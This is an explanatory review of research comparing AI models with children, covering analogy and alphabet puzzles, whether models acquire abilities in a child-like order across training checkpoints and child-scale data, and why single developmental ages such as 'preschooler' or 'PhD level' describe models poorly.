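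Telling the models the correct rule didn't solve the problem. Yiu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble extending a rule to a new context. Poor perception is a simpler explanation for some of the errors, since a model that can't distinguish an object from its mirror image will choose the wrong picture even if it knows what "flipped" means. The near-chance mental rotation scores in LEVANTE-bench make this plausible. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking models to describe each of the three answer pictures before choosing one.

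The team also writes that models don't match a three-year-old on number and reflection. The children's average age was just over 4, and each child answered only two trials for each kind of change, so the data better support a comparison with preschoolers as a group than with three-year-olds. Children also did worse on the third question when they hadn't answered the first two, so their advantage depended partly on those earlier questions, which drew their attention to the change.

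The BabyVision scores show how much models' visual performance has risen in the two years since the KiVA tests. *ARCANA* (2026), a newer analogy benchmark, includes GPT-5.2. Even the strongest models solved only some of its problems, and most did better with text alone than with text and pictures. But its puzzles differ from KiVA's, so these results can't show whether current models would still fall behind preschoolers on KiVA.

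### Analogies in words

Young children often solve analogies by association. If horse goes with stable, a four-year-old may say that chicken goes with egg, while an older child is more likely to say chicken coop. In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same habit in eight models. They used answers from 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 who had played an analogy game with five answer options on a learning website.

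Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84% to 86% on the complete analogies, better than the 12-year-olds and about as well as adults. The researchers then deleted the first half of each analogy, leaving only a phrase such as "chicken belongs to". The same three models still chose the intended answer 58% to 62% of the time, apparently by association. Adults did so 57% of the time, so this ability isn't specific to children. The result also doesn't show that models ignore the first half when they have it.

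Johnson and colleagues made a more informative comparison by removing, for each model, the items it had solved without the first half. Claude got 80% of its remaining items right. On those same items, 12-year-olds got 44% right and 7-year-olds 15%, less than the 20% expected from guessing. Association can't easily explain Claude's score. The models' errors matched the children's only loosely. GPT-4o's and Gemini's errors were somewhat closer to those of adults, although only four adults had answered each item.

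### Copying a grid

*Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with visitors to an Amsterdam science museum. The visitors saw one coloured grid change into another and had to change a third grid in the same way. On the easier set, children aged 3 to 5 got 17% right, those aged 6 to 8 got 50% and those aged 9 to 11 got 74%. The 26 models, from 2023 and early 2024, averaged 33%.

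The average model scored between the two youngest groups, and models made some of the same mistakes as young children, often copying one of the grids. But they also made mistakes that were much rarer in people, such as combining the coloured squares of all three grids. Some models treated the colours as numbers and subtracted them, taking teal (4) from purple (6) to get orange (2).

People saw colours, while the models received number codes, which encouraged arithmetic. Opiełka and colleagues point out that GPT-4 Vision made many such errors even though it also received the pictures. But it still had the number codes, so the format may still have caused the errors.

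### Unfamiliar alphabets

Some of the best evidence for Gopnik's side comes from a puzzle that needs almost no knowledge. If "a b" changes to "a c", what does "g h" change to? Most people say "g i", moving the last letter one place along. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave such puzzles to Dutch children aged 7 to 9, adults and four models, then repeated the puzzles with the Greek alphabet and with an ordered list of keyboard symbols, which the children knew as "secret code" letters.

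| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did as well with symbols as with letters, but every model did much worse with symbols. Claude 3.5 could name the next or previous symbol about as well as the next or previous letter, so not knowing the order doesn't fully explain why it did worse. Stevenson and colleagues think the models lack a flexible idea of an alphabet as any ordered sequence.

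Another possible reason is that the team limited each answer to ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This left room for the answer but not for written working, and models that reason before answering often do better on unfamiliar problems. The team also notes that in another study GPT-4 could solve puzzles with new alphabets by writing and running code that numbered the characters, a method an eight-year-old is unlikely to use. No one seems to have published a rerun with the reasoning models of 2026.

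News coverage overstated how current and general the result was. The University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* (December 2025) reported that children scored 67% and "today's leading AI models" only 34%. Those figures are for the symbols alone, and the 34% is an average of four models from 2024. With ordinary letters, three of the four models beat the children.

### Do the discoveries of 2026 refute the argument?

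In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2 and nobody knew the answer, so the system can't have been passing on a known one. Yiu's claim that models can't improve on what people already think is therefore false of current systems.

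Gopnik's side can fairly reply that these systems no longer learn only by imitation. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful methods more likely. *REASONING GYM* supplies problems for this purpose. A model can then make discoveries by trying ideas and finding out which ones fail, much as a child does with a blicket detector. On this reading, the discoveries support the claim that imitation alone isn't enough. The original paper's title even qualified what models cannot do with "(yet)".

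The reply is fair, but it changes the argument from a contrast between children and AI to a contrast between two ways of training AI, both of which the leading developers now use.

Gopnik could also argue that mathematics requires a different kind of exploration. People pose the problem, and a proof checker can determine with near certainty whether a solution is right. A child has to get evidence from the world, often without knowing what the question is.

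Discoveries in biology are closer to this, and one has led to a dispute over the distinction Gopnik draws. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), the researcher Mario Rodríguez Mestre called it essentially the same finding as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations. Even if the agents found the system independently, they searched data that people had collected, and the system's function was still unknown in early October.

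AI research offers a clearer case of a model choosing experiments and learning from the results. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments on eight open-ended research tasks while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the human experts' attempts. This is strong evidence that models can explore, although people chose the eight tasks.

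The remaining contrast is that children decide for themselves what to investigate and consider possibilities that nobody has suggested. After the machine lit up, the children in the 2022 blicket experiment kept playing and changed the order of the objects, although no one had hinted that order might matter. Researchers could build a machine for which order does matter and give it to four-year-olds and a current model without listing the possible rules. If only the children discovered the rule, Gopnik would have much better evidence than the 2022 and 2023 tool and blicket studies provide. If the model also discovered it, without anyone asking it to keep looking, little of the contrast would remain.

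## Do models acquire abilities in the order children do?

Some abilities appear in the same order in models as in children. For example, speech models learn to tell speech sounds apart before they recognise words. But a word's frequency affects when language models learn it far more than it affects when children do. Models that learn in different ways can also go through the same stages.

### Training, size and releases

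Researchers have looked for a developmental trajectory in three kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | What changes | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one training run | How much the model has learned from | Which scores rose first in that model |
| Finished models of growing size | Number of parameters, and often the training data | Which scores depend most on size |
| Successive releases | Size, data, design and training method | What developers have improved |

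Only checkpoints saved during training come close to a record of a child's development, because they show the same network at different times. The size trends in LEVANTE-bench and CoreCognition compare separate models, so they don't show the order in which any one model acquired its abilities. Successive releases differ in so many ways that an improvement could come from better data, a new design or extra training on similar tests.

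Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish training checkpoints, so most of the evidence comes from small open models. Pythia, a family of open language models, has 154 checkpoints per model, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms. The checkpoints are from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then from every thousandth step. Without the early ones, abilities acquired within the first thousand steps would all seem to appear at once.

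Even with checkpoints, the order of acquisition can depend on the pass mark. Suppose a model's score on test A quickly reaches 60% and stays there, while its score on test B climbs slowly to 90%. The model acquired A first if the pass mark is 50%, but if the pass mark is 70%, it acquired B and never acquired A.

### OpenCLIP becomes more like people, mostly

For DevBench, Tan and colleagues followed one model, OpenCLIP, through 32 checkpoints. OpenCLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture. It doesn't write answers as newer vision-language models do, but its checkpoints were public.

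DevBench has seven tasks on vocabulary, grammar and meaning. Five include data from children, and the other two have data only from adults. On five tasks, DevBench uses a version of the divergence later used in LEVANTE-bench to measure the gap between the model's response pattern and people's, so lower numbers mean the model responds more like people. The last column gives the gap between two random halves of the human participants, where it could be calculated.

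| Task | People tested | Untrained network | OpenCLIP | People |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Look at the named picture (two options) | 18 to 30 months | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Choose the named picture (four options) | 3 to 12 years, adults | 0.740 | 0.188 | 0.091 |
| Match a phrase or sentence to a picture | 11 to 12 years | 0.908 | 0.683 | 0.028 |
| Match sentences that differ only in word order | Adults | 0.258 | 0.255 | |
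| Say the first word that comes to mind | Children, adults | 0.495 | 0.495 | |

Training brought OpenCLIP closer to people on the first four tasks. The change was large on the two vocabulary tasks, and on the easier one the model ended up almost as close to toddlers as toddlers are to each other. It remained far from children on the children's grammar test, and it barely got closer to people on word order.

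On word association, all nine models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 0.495, and so did the untrained network. Tan and colleagues take this flat result to mean that the model's representation of language didn't change much, but a measure on which trained and untrained models score the same can't show whether training had an effect.

The best evidence of a developmental trajectory comes from the four-option vocabulary task, where early checkpoints were most similar to younger children and later ones to older children and adults. The model's improved accuracy explains part of this pattern, since older children also get more words right, and accuracy was the best predictor of human similarity across the models in the study.

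The other two tasks measure which pictures people treat as alike, and a higher score means the model is more similar to people. One uses the looking times of 73 infants aged 4 to 14 months. The untrained network scored 0.246, almost the same as the infants' similarity to each other (0.251), while the trained model scored only 0.031. Perhaps infants' looking depends on simple visual differences that even an untrained network detects. On the other task, which uses adults' judgements, the score fell across checkpoints, although the finished model still scored higher than the untrained network.

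Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, found a different pattern in language models. They tested ten model families on number, language, concepts and reasoning with unfamiliar problems, using whatever checkpoints were available. Regardless of size, the models best matched children's cognitive development during a particular window in training. Training before that window seemed to prepare them to learn quickly. Further training after it continued to reduce their prediction error but didn't make them more like people.

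The two studies are compatible if a model goes through a child-like phase before giving more adult answers. In that case, the finished version may be the wrong one to test for a psychologist who wants to model a child's thinking. Most age comparisons so far have used finished models.

### Which words come first?

Psychologists usually use parents' reports to work out when children learn words. They fit a curve to the reports to find a word's age of acquisition, which is the age at which half of children say it. This age depends on the word's frequency, length, word class and concreteness.

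*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) estimates when language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, acquire each of more than 600 words taken from a standard questionnaire for parents. It dates each word's acquisition from changes in its surprisal during training. Surprisal is higher when the model assigns the word a lower probability in context.

Word frequency had a much stronger effect on the models than on children. Word length, word class and concreteness also had markedly different effects. Children usually say "ball" long before "the", although adults say "the" far more often. A model that learns only from text lacks the interest in objects that could lead a child to learn "ball" first. But children and models were both slower to learn words that tend to occur in long sentences.

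Chang and Bergen conclude that interaction and physical experience are important in children's word learning. That is plausible, but the measurements for children and models aren't quite equivalent. To say "ball", a child has to be able to pronounce it and want to talk about a ball, while a model only has to predict the word in the right place. Some of the difference between children and models might disappear if researchers recorded when children first understand words instead of when they first say them.

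The kind of text may matter as well. *Predicting Age of Acquisition in Early Word Learning Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a small language model that learned from speech addressed to children. A word's average surprisal in that model was a good predictor of the age at which children learn it. This suggests that the order in which children learn words depends partly on how predictable those words are in the speech they hear. It doesn't show that the model learned the words in the same order, because the researchers didn't use surprisal to date the model's own learning.

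### Dating a grammatical rule

Grammar needs a different method because researchers can't ask a partly trained model whether it knows a rule. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) counted a grammatical structure as learned from the point in training when a model began to assign a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one, as Tan and colleagues explain in DevBench.

According to *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), language models first learn which short sequences of words are common, and only later refine their predictions for rarer ones. A model may therefore rate "the child has" as more likely than "the child have" just because that sequence was more common in its training data. To find out when a model learns subject-verb agreement, researchers need sentences such as "the child near the dogs has", where the word next to the verb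 suggests the wrong form.

The same study found that models sometimes "forget" a prediction they had learned, especially for rare words. Recording only a single date of acquisition would miss this.

### Fifteen models from 2019 to 2024

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Babbling to Fluency*, looked for a developmental order in successive releases, from GPT-2 and RoBERTa to Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They sorted existing language tests into three stages:

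- up to age 6, understanding words and simple sentences, including "because", "if" and "why";
- ages 6 to 12, more complex grammar;
- after age 12, words with several meanings and logical reasoning.

If later abilities depend on earlier ones, a model that does well at the third stage should also do well at the first two. The results didn't fit this prediction. Most models did at least as well on the second stage as on the first. RoBERTa and T5 were half as accurate as the other models at understanding single words, apparently because they had trouble with questions that relied on context. Yang and colleagues conclude that differences in training data explain the results better than human development does.

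The data explanation is reasonable, but the study is a weak test of developmental order. All the models were fully trained, and the tests weren't made for children. The "because, if, why" questions, for example, come from a general dataset for language models, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A six-year-old who uses "because" correctly in conversation might fail many of them. Without children's scores on the same questions, nobody knows whether the first stage is easier than the second.

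### How much more data does a model get?

*Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) reviews simulations that use 3,200 hours of speech as an estimate of what a child hears in the first three years. At 150 words a minute, that is about 29 million words.

Each Pythia model processed about 300 billion tokens. If a token averages three quarters of a word, this is nearly 8,000 times what the three-year-old has heard, and the child would need more than 20,000 years to hear that much. Leading commercial models have used much more text. For images, OpenCLIP processed 32 billion, which a child would need about 2,400 years to see at one image a second for ten hours a day.

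It is almost impossible to match points in a large model's training to a child's age. Pythia trains for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each, so within its first 20 steps it has processed as much language as a three-year-old has encountered, yet it has barely begun to learn. Researchers who use large models can compare the order in which abilities appear, but not the amount of experience each ability takes. To compare both, they have to train models on about as much data as a child gets.

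### Training on a child's share

BabyLM, a research challenge for small language models, limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words. By the estimate above, that is about one year or ten years of listening. The two BabyLM models that Dhole tested on BabyReasoningBench had almost the same average score, but the one trained on ten times as much text scored higher on ten tasks, lower on seven and the same on two. With more text, the score rose from 64% to 100% on physical cause and effect but fell from 100% to 55% on conservation of number.

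Children don't usually lose conservation once they have it, so this fall in score looks unlike development. But each task has only 11 questions, ten of which are variants of the first, so a model biased toward the wrong kind of answer can fail nearly all of them. The two scores also come from separate models rather than one model tested twice. Both models would need testing on many more independent questions before a fall like this meant much.

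Other teams train models on video from cameras that children wear on their heads. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used SAYCam, a collection of 478 hours of recordings from three children aged about 6 to 32 months. They tested their model on ten tasks adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standardised tests with age norms for infants and toddlers. Adults averaged 93.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5 87.6% and their model 63.9%, while guessing would give 31.8%.

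The baby model scored 96.4% at matching objects by orientation and 99.7% at choosing which of two simple pictures showed more items, but only 32.4% at naming pictures, where guessing would give 25%. The team had first trained it on about 113,000 examples of the benchmark's own kinds of task, so these scores may not show that it learns about number and orientation before words, which would be the reverse of what a parent would notice. On the two tasks left out of this training, it scored close to chance, even though one of them, recognising how many items are in a small group, is similar to the counting it had practised.

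The Toolbox's age norms don't apply to these scores because Wang and colleagues adapted the tasks, replacing cartoons with photographs from the children's cameras and eye tracking with multiple choice. They have begun testing children on the new versions but expect this to take a couple of years.

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at why word learning is so hard from this kind of video. The team trained two types of model on 863 hours from BabyView, a larger collection of head-camera recordings. One was CLIP+, which learns to match text to pictures, and the other was LLaVA, which learns to write captions. Each model was tested on words from its own training data. With two options per question, CLIP+ scored 53.6% and LLaVA 50.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same two designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar amount of captioned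 photographs.

Captions describe the picture, but parents often talk about something the child isn't looking at. To test whether this explains the difference, Lin and colleagues moved some of the captions to the wrong photographs:

| Captions on the wrong photograph | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 64.6% | 55.3% |
| 75% | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| 100% | 48.8% | 49.4% |

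The experiment shows that both models need some match between words and pictures. CLIP+ still scored 61.2% with three quarters of the captions moved, but by then LLaVA had fallen to about chance. Mismatches alone may therefore be enough to explain LLaVA's failure on children's video, but perhaps not CLIP+'s. The captions that weren't moved described their photographs in full sentences of about ten words, whereas speech in BabyView averages five words per utterance and may refer to something that happened a moment ago. Children can also follow a parent's gaze or pointing finger, which Lin and colleagues suggest building into future models.

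### Seeing in stages

Models have had much more success learning to see from children's video. Aw and colleagues trained a zero-shot world model on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of waking experience. It identified the farther of two points with over 90% accuracy. Its training included no examples of this task, although the researchers wrote the procedure that extracts a depth judgement from its predictions.

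They also tracked the model across its checkpoints, measuring how long each ability took to reach 80% of its total improvement. If a score starts at 50% and peaks at 90%, that point is 82%. The last column below converts shares of training into days, using the researchers' estimate that the whole run corresponds to about 95 waking days.

| Ability | Share of training | Waking days |
|---|---:|---:|
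| Judging which point is farther away | 4.6% | 4 |
| Predicting how hands move objects | 8.7% | 8 |
| Tracking points from one frame to the next | 17.4% | 17 |
| Picking out separate objects | 69.8% | 66 |

The days do not correspond to children's ages. Infants in Held's experiments began, between 10 and 20 weeks of age, to prefer displays with visible depth, and the children who wore the cameras were already at least five months old.

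Aw and colleagues warn that the order in which abilities appear partly reflects the design of the tests. The model judges depth by tracking how points shift between a left-eye and a right-eye image, so depth depends on tracking. Yet depth appears to arrive first, probably because rough tracking is enough to tell which of two points is farther away, while the tracking test requires precise positions. A researcher who knew only the order might have wrongly concluded that tracking builds on depth.

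The team also trained a version of the model on 132 hours of recordings from one child, in a single pass and in order of the child's age. It performed about as well as a version trained on the same child's recordings in mixed order. At least for these visual skills, the model didn't need to see the recordings in the order the child lived them.

### MetaEval and infant trajectories

Most studies of infants test only one or two ages, and their results don't always replicate. MetaEval, which Cruz Blandón, Cristia and Räsänen introduced in 2023, therefore uses meta-analyses, which combine many experiments. It works like this:

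1. Researchers take a meta-analysis of one ability, such as telling vowels apart, and estimate how the size of the effect changes with infants' age.
2. They train a model on speech and stop at several points. The amount of speech it has heard stands for its age.
3. At each point, they give the model a version of the original infant experiments, with the same speech sounds where possible.
4. They fit a curve to the model's results and compare it with the infants' curve.

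They then repeat this for other abilities without adjusting the model in between. This requirement is useful because a designer can usually tune a model to reproduce one curve, but would find it much harder to reproduce several at once.

Testing a model at several points in training can show when it learned an ability, which a final score cannot. Lavechin and colleagues trained a speech model called STELA on English or French audiobooks, then tested whether it could tell speech sounds apart. In the language it was trained on, it scored 75% after 50 hours of audio and 81% after 3,200. Fifty hours corresponds to the first two or three weeks of a child's life, so most of the model's progress came very early.

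STELA was better at telling apart the sounds of its training language than those of the other language, as infants become with their native language. But infants get worse at telling some foreign sounds apart as they develop, while STELA steadily improved. The comparison isn't exact, because infant studies concentrate on contrasts missing from the child's own language, and Lavechin and colleagues tested every contrast. When they replaced the audiobooks with recordings from children's homes, the model no longer showed the same advantage for its training language. Some of the advantage returned after they built in aids such as a way to separate speech from other sounds.

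### What does a shared order show?

The usual argument for studying order is that a match between models and children is unlikely to be a coincidence. Three abilities can appear in 6 orders, four in 24 and ten in more than 3.6 million. If all orders were equally likely, even a match on five abilities would have only a 1 in 120 chance of happening by coincidence.

Some orders of learning are more likely than others, because some things are harder for any learner. Learners get more chances to learn common words than rare ones, and it is hard to recognise "bit" without being able to tell it from "bat". *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this argument about the brain. As language models train, their internal representations first resemble those in children's brains and later include features found only in adults' brains. The review suggests that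 the layered structure of language may push any learning system, biological or artificial, along a similar path.

In an experiment Räsänen describes, Khorrami and colleagues (2023) trained speech models to predict speech from earlier speech and to match speech to pictures, varying the balance between the two. Whatever the balance, even when training concentrated on meaning from the start, the models first learned to tell sounds apart, then to recognise words, and finally to link words to objects. Infants follow a similar sequence, and psychologists have sometimes taken this to mean that infants work on sounds before moving on to words. The experiment shows that a learner can follow the same sequence without working on sounds first.

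Acquiring abilities in the same order is weak evidence that models and children learn in the same way. A different order is also hard to interpret, because the same learner might acquire words in another order if it heard different speech. Chang and Bergen's models, for example, differed from children both in how they learned and in what they learned from.

The order in which abilities appear doesn't establish that one depends on another, either, as the depth and tracking results show. Researchers can test for dependence in a model by changing the order of its training. Khorrami and Räsänen did this in 2025 with a model trained on speech that named objects about as often as an infant hears them named. The model learned words if it was first trained on speech alone for a simulated six months, but not if it was trained on speech and pictures together from the start. This is much better evidence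 than order alone that word learning depends on earlier exposure to speech, at least in this model and with so few naming events.

Infants' early experience varies naturally, which lets researchers study differences they couldn't impose. Babies born early, for example, hear less muffled speech in the womb, and in one study they were slower to learn to distinguish tones. Cruz Blandón and colleagues (2025) simulated this difference by giving some models filtered speech before "birth" and others none. If models and infants learn in the same way, the same change in experience should shift both trajectories in the same direction. The filtered speech changed the models' trajectories considerably but didn't generally bring them closer to the infants'.

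## Can a model be given a single developmental age?

A single age describes current models poorly. In a 2026 test modelled on the Wechsler scale for children, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored well below the average seven-year-old on visual reasoning and well above the average sixteen-year-old on verbal ability. An overall age averaged from these scores would describe neither ability.

### From preschooler to PhD

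Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains one of the best-known age scales for AI. Two leaders of OpenAI have offered their own. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, gave hers in a June 2024 interview at Dartmouth's engineering school. Golec (2024), in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, reports on her appearance there, and Digital Trends quotes the comparison. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave his at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

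| | Aschenbrenner | Murati | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Preschooler | | |
| GPT-3 | Elementary schooler | Toddler | High school student |
| GPT-4 | Smart high schooler | Smart high schooler | College student |
| Next generation | | PhD, for specific tasks | PhD-level expert in any topic |

The three disagree about GPT-3's age by more than ten years, and none of them based the ages on a test with child norms. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, Aschenbrenner relied on an impression of what would have been impressive in a child of that age. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could produce a semi-coherent story about unicorns, although it could barely count to five. For GPT-4, Aschenbrenner also cited exams such as the SAT, on which it beat most high school students.

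Aschenbrenner calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed", but still uses this one to forecast another jump by 2027 as large as the one from preschooler to high schooler. For this to make sense, ranking the models correctly isn't enough, because the difference between a preschooler and a high schooler must also be an amount that can be added again above the high schooler. Lawfare lists the high-schooler claim as the first "leap of faith" in the argument. The forecast could still turn out right, because Aschenbrenner based the expected progress on trends in computing power and algorithms, not on how children develop.

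A PhD, the top of the scale, certifies years of study in one subject rather than a stage of development, and most people grow up without getting one. The scale starts with what nearly every child learns and ends with specialist knowledge, which is easier for a model to get from text. In remarks quoted by Windows Central, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense because the models have some abilities at that level but don't perform at it in every area. Murati's claim allows for this unevenness because it is limited to "specific tasks", but Altman's covers "any topic".

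Estimates of a model's developmental age differ even when they come from real tests. Kosinski compared GPT-4 with six-year-olds on false-belief stories, while the Piagetian questions in CogLM placed it at the level of a 20-year-old.

### Why testers distrust age equivalents

Psychologists who design tests often advise against age equivalents even for children, largely because the same age equivalent can mean very different things on two tests. Suppose an eight-year-old gets the average six-year-old's score on both vocabulary and copying shapes:

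| | Vocabulary | Copying shapes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average gain per year | 6 points | 2 points |
| Standard deviation at age 8 | 6 points | 8 points |
| Points below the average eight-year-old | 12 | 4 |
| Standard deviations below average | 2 | 0.5 |
| Eight-year-olds who score lower | 2% | 31% |

This child has an age equivalent of six in both vocabulary and copying shapes, but is far behind in the first and ordinary at the second. The Wechsler scale would show the difference, with scores of 70 for vocabulary and 92.5 for copying.

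An age equivalent can also lead people to imagine a younger child. An eleven-year-old with the average score of a seven-year-old may have passed some hard items and missed some easy ones, and has four more years of experience to draw on. The total score doesn't show this. Test publishers may also have to estimate the averages for ages between or outside the groups they tested.

For a child, the usual remedy is a deviation score. For a model, researchers first have to choose a reference age.

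### One model, four reference ages

Shen and colleagues made this choice four times in ChildAgentEval, their set of ten browser-based tests. The tests follow some of the rules that examiners use. Each begins with an item suited to the chosen age, returns to easier items if the model fails the first two, and ends after a set number of zeros in a row. Two people who didn't know which model they were grading scored every open-ended answer, and a third settled disagreements.

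In the basic version, the prompt gave the model an age to act. These are GPT-5.4's results on the Wechsler scale, where 100 is average:

| Age in prompt and norms | Share of points | Overall | Verbal | Working memory | Visual and abstract reasoning | Speed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 53% | 131 | 180 | 180 | 70 | 79 |
| 10 | 49% | 120 | 174 | 180 | 56 | 65 |
| 13 | 46% | 102 | 144 | 171 | 52 | 52 |
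| 16 | 52% | 103 | 137 | 167 | 52 | 68 |

The effect of the reference age is clearest in the working memory column. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on either memory test at any age, so its score fell from 180 to 167 only because the norms changed.

None of the four scores behind the overall score of 103 is within 30 points of 100, although the overall score alone suggests an ordinary sixteen-year-old. A psychologist who saw gaps this large in a child would normally interpret the separate scores and give little weight to the overall one.

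The speed score also depends on how quickly the model's servers reply and the browser tools act, because it counts the items completed in a fixed time. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these delays from the model's own processing time. Faster servers could therefore raise the model's overall "age" without any change to the model.

Other models had different profiles. On a test of identifying which pictures belong together, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 82% of the points and GPT-5.4 earned 7% when prompted as a seven-year-old. This helped Gemini reach a score of 108 for visual and abstract reasoning, slightly above the average seven-year-old, but it fell behind the norms at older ages.

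Gemini's vocabulary scores varied erratically with the age it was prompted to play: it earned 12% of the points as a seven-year-old, 79% as a ten-year-old, 75% as a thirteen-year-old and 24% as a sixteen-year-old. The stopping rule may be part of the reason, since the model lost the points for every later item after a few bad answers in a row. Shen and colleagues ran each combination of model, prompt and age only once, so their results can't show how much the scores would vary on a second attempt.

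### KidGym: abilities without an age

A test can also borrow from the Wechsler scales without calculating an age. In *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) present KidGym, a set of 12 small games on a grid. The games cover five abilities, not including speed: carrying out instructions, memory, learning, planning and perceptual reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that a model's abilities don't correspond one-to-one with human ones, so they redefined each ability for models. The human scores come from students aged 20 to 25, so KidGym can't show what age a model has reached.

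GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model tested, performed very unevenly. At the hardest level, it picked out the objects it had been shown earlier in 99% of rounds. It found the best solution in only 11% of mazes with three locked doors, about the same as choosing actions at random (12%). People solved 97% of those mazes.

Even a score for one ability can hide a large gap. Two of the games test perceptual reasoning by having the model complete a picture. At the easiest level, GPT-5 succeeded 74% of the time when the picture showed something recognisable, such as an animal, but only 30% of the time when it was an abstract pattern of blocks. Guessing would give 25%. An average of the two would overstate how well the model handles abstract pictures and understate how well it handles recognisable ones.

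Ye and colleagues also conclude that models have trouble when a task combines several abilities, but their evidence is mixed. GPT-5's success rate on an easy maze fell from 97% to 62% when it also had to remember where a diamond was hidden. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed an animal picture about as well from memory as when they could see the original. The picture results contradict the paper's claim that all models did significantly worse on the memory versions of both tasks.

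### Four chatbots and a human-like structure

The opposite approach is to give chatbots tests from research on human development and check whether their abilities are organised the way human abilities are. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2025) did this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in *Species of Mind*. Their main test has 85 questions on reasoning about categories, numbers, causes, space and logic.

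| | Correct |
|---|---:|
| ChatGPT | 90.4% |
| Gemini | 87.9% |
| Grok | 78.0% |
| University students | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek | 66.1% |
| 18-year-olds | 56.5% |
| 15-year-olds | 45.9% |

On this total, three of the chatbots scored higher than the average university student, but the students did better on visual and spatial questions and on finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. Demetriou and colleagues describe the result as "savant-like intelligence".

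A separate puzzle shows how much a chatbot's apparent age can depend on presentation. The solver fills a gap in a four-by-four grid so that every row and column has one square, one triangle, one circle and one cross. Eight-year-olds get nearly all of these right. When the researchers uploaded the puzzles as a PDF, ChatGPT and Grok did very badly, while Gemini and DeepSeek either called the puzzles impossible or gave irrelevant answers. When the researchers sent a screenshot of each puzzle instead, ChatGPT and Gemini solved them all. The change in file format moved ChatGPT from far below an eight-year-old's level to the top of the scale.

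The main evidence for a human-like structure is that questions designed for later stages of development were also harder for the chatbots. A follow-up, *Profiles of Mind* (2026), concludes that the structure of mental processes in people and models is "highly similar", but also reports that all four chatbots underperformed on visual and spatial tasks. The two findings are compatible, because the questions within each subject can get harder for a model in the same order as for people, even if the model is much better at one subject than another.

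Four chatbots are also too few to show which abilities go together, because even a correlation of 0.9 between two tests would not be statistically significant in a sample that small.

### Do models' abilities rise together?

A single developmental age describes children fairly well because their abilities grow together. Older children do better on almost every test, and among children of the same age, those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists disagree about the reasons. Children's brains mature as they gain schooling and experience, and all three could help with many tasks. Demetriou and colleagues propose, more specifically, that a core process of searching for information, relating it and abstracting from it supports reasoning in every subject.

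A single developmental age is meaningful for children because their abilities tend to develop together. A typical seven-year-old has an age equivalent close to seven on every test. GPT-5.4's age equivalent is below seven for visual and abstract reasoning and above sixteen for verbal ability, so no single age is close to both.

Yet models' abilities seem to correlate in at least some studies. Demetriou and colleagues cite research that found a structure close to the human one, with a general factor at the top. A general factor is a statistical summary of how much test-takers who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. In the title of a 2024 paper cited by Shen and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac report "interrelated cognitive-like capabilities" in language models and ask whether they indicate general intelligence or achievement.

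KidGym shows the same tendency. Across the 13 model versions in Ye and colleagues' results, the correlation between scores for remembering objects and completing animal pictures, both at the hardest level, works out at about 0.88.

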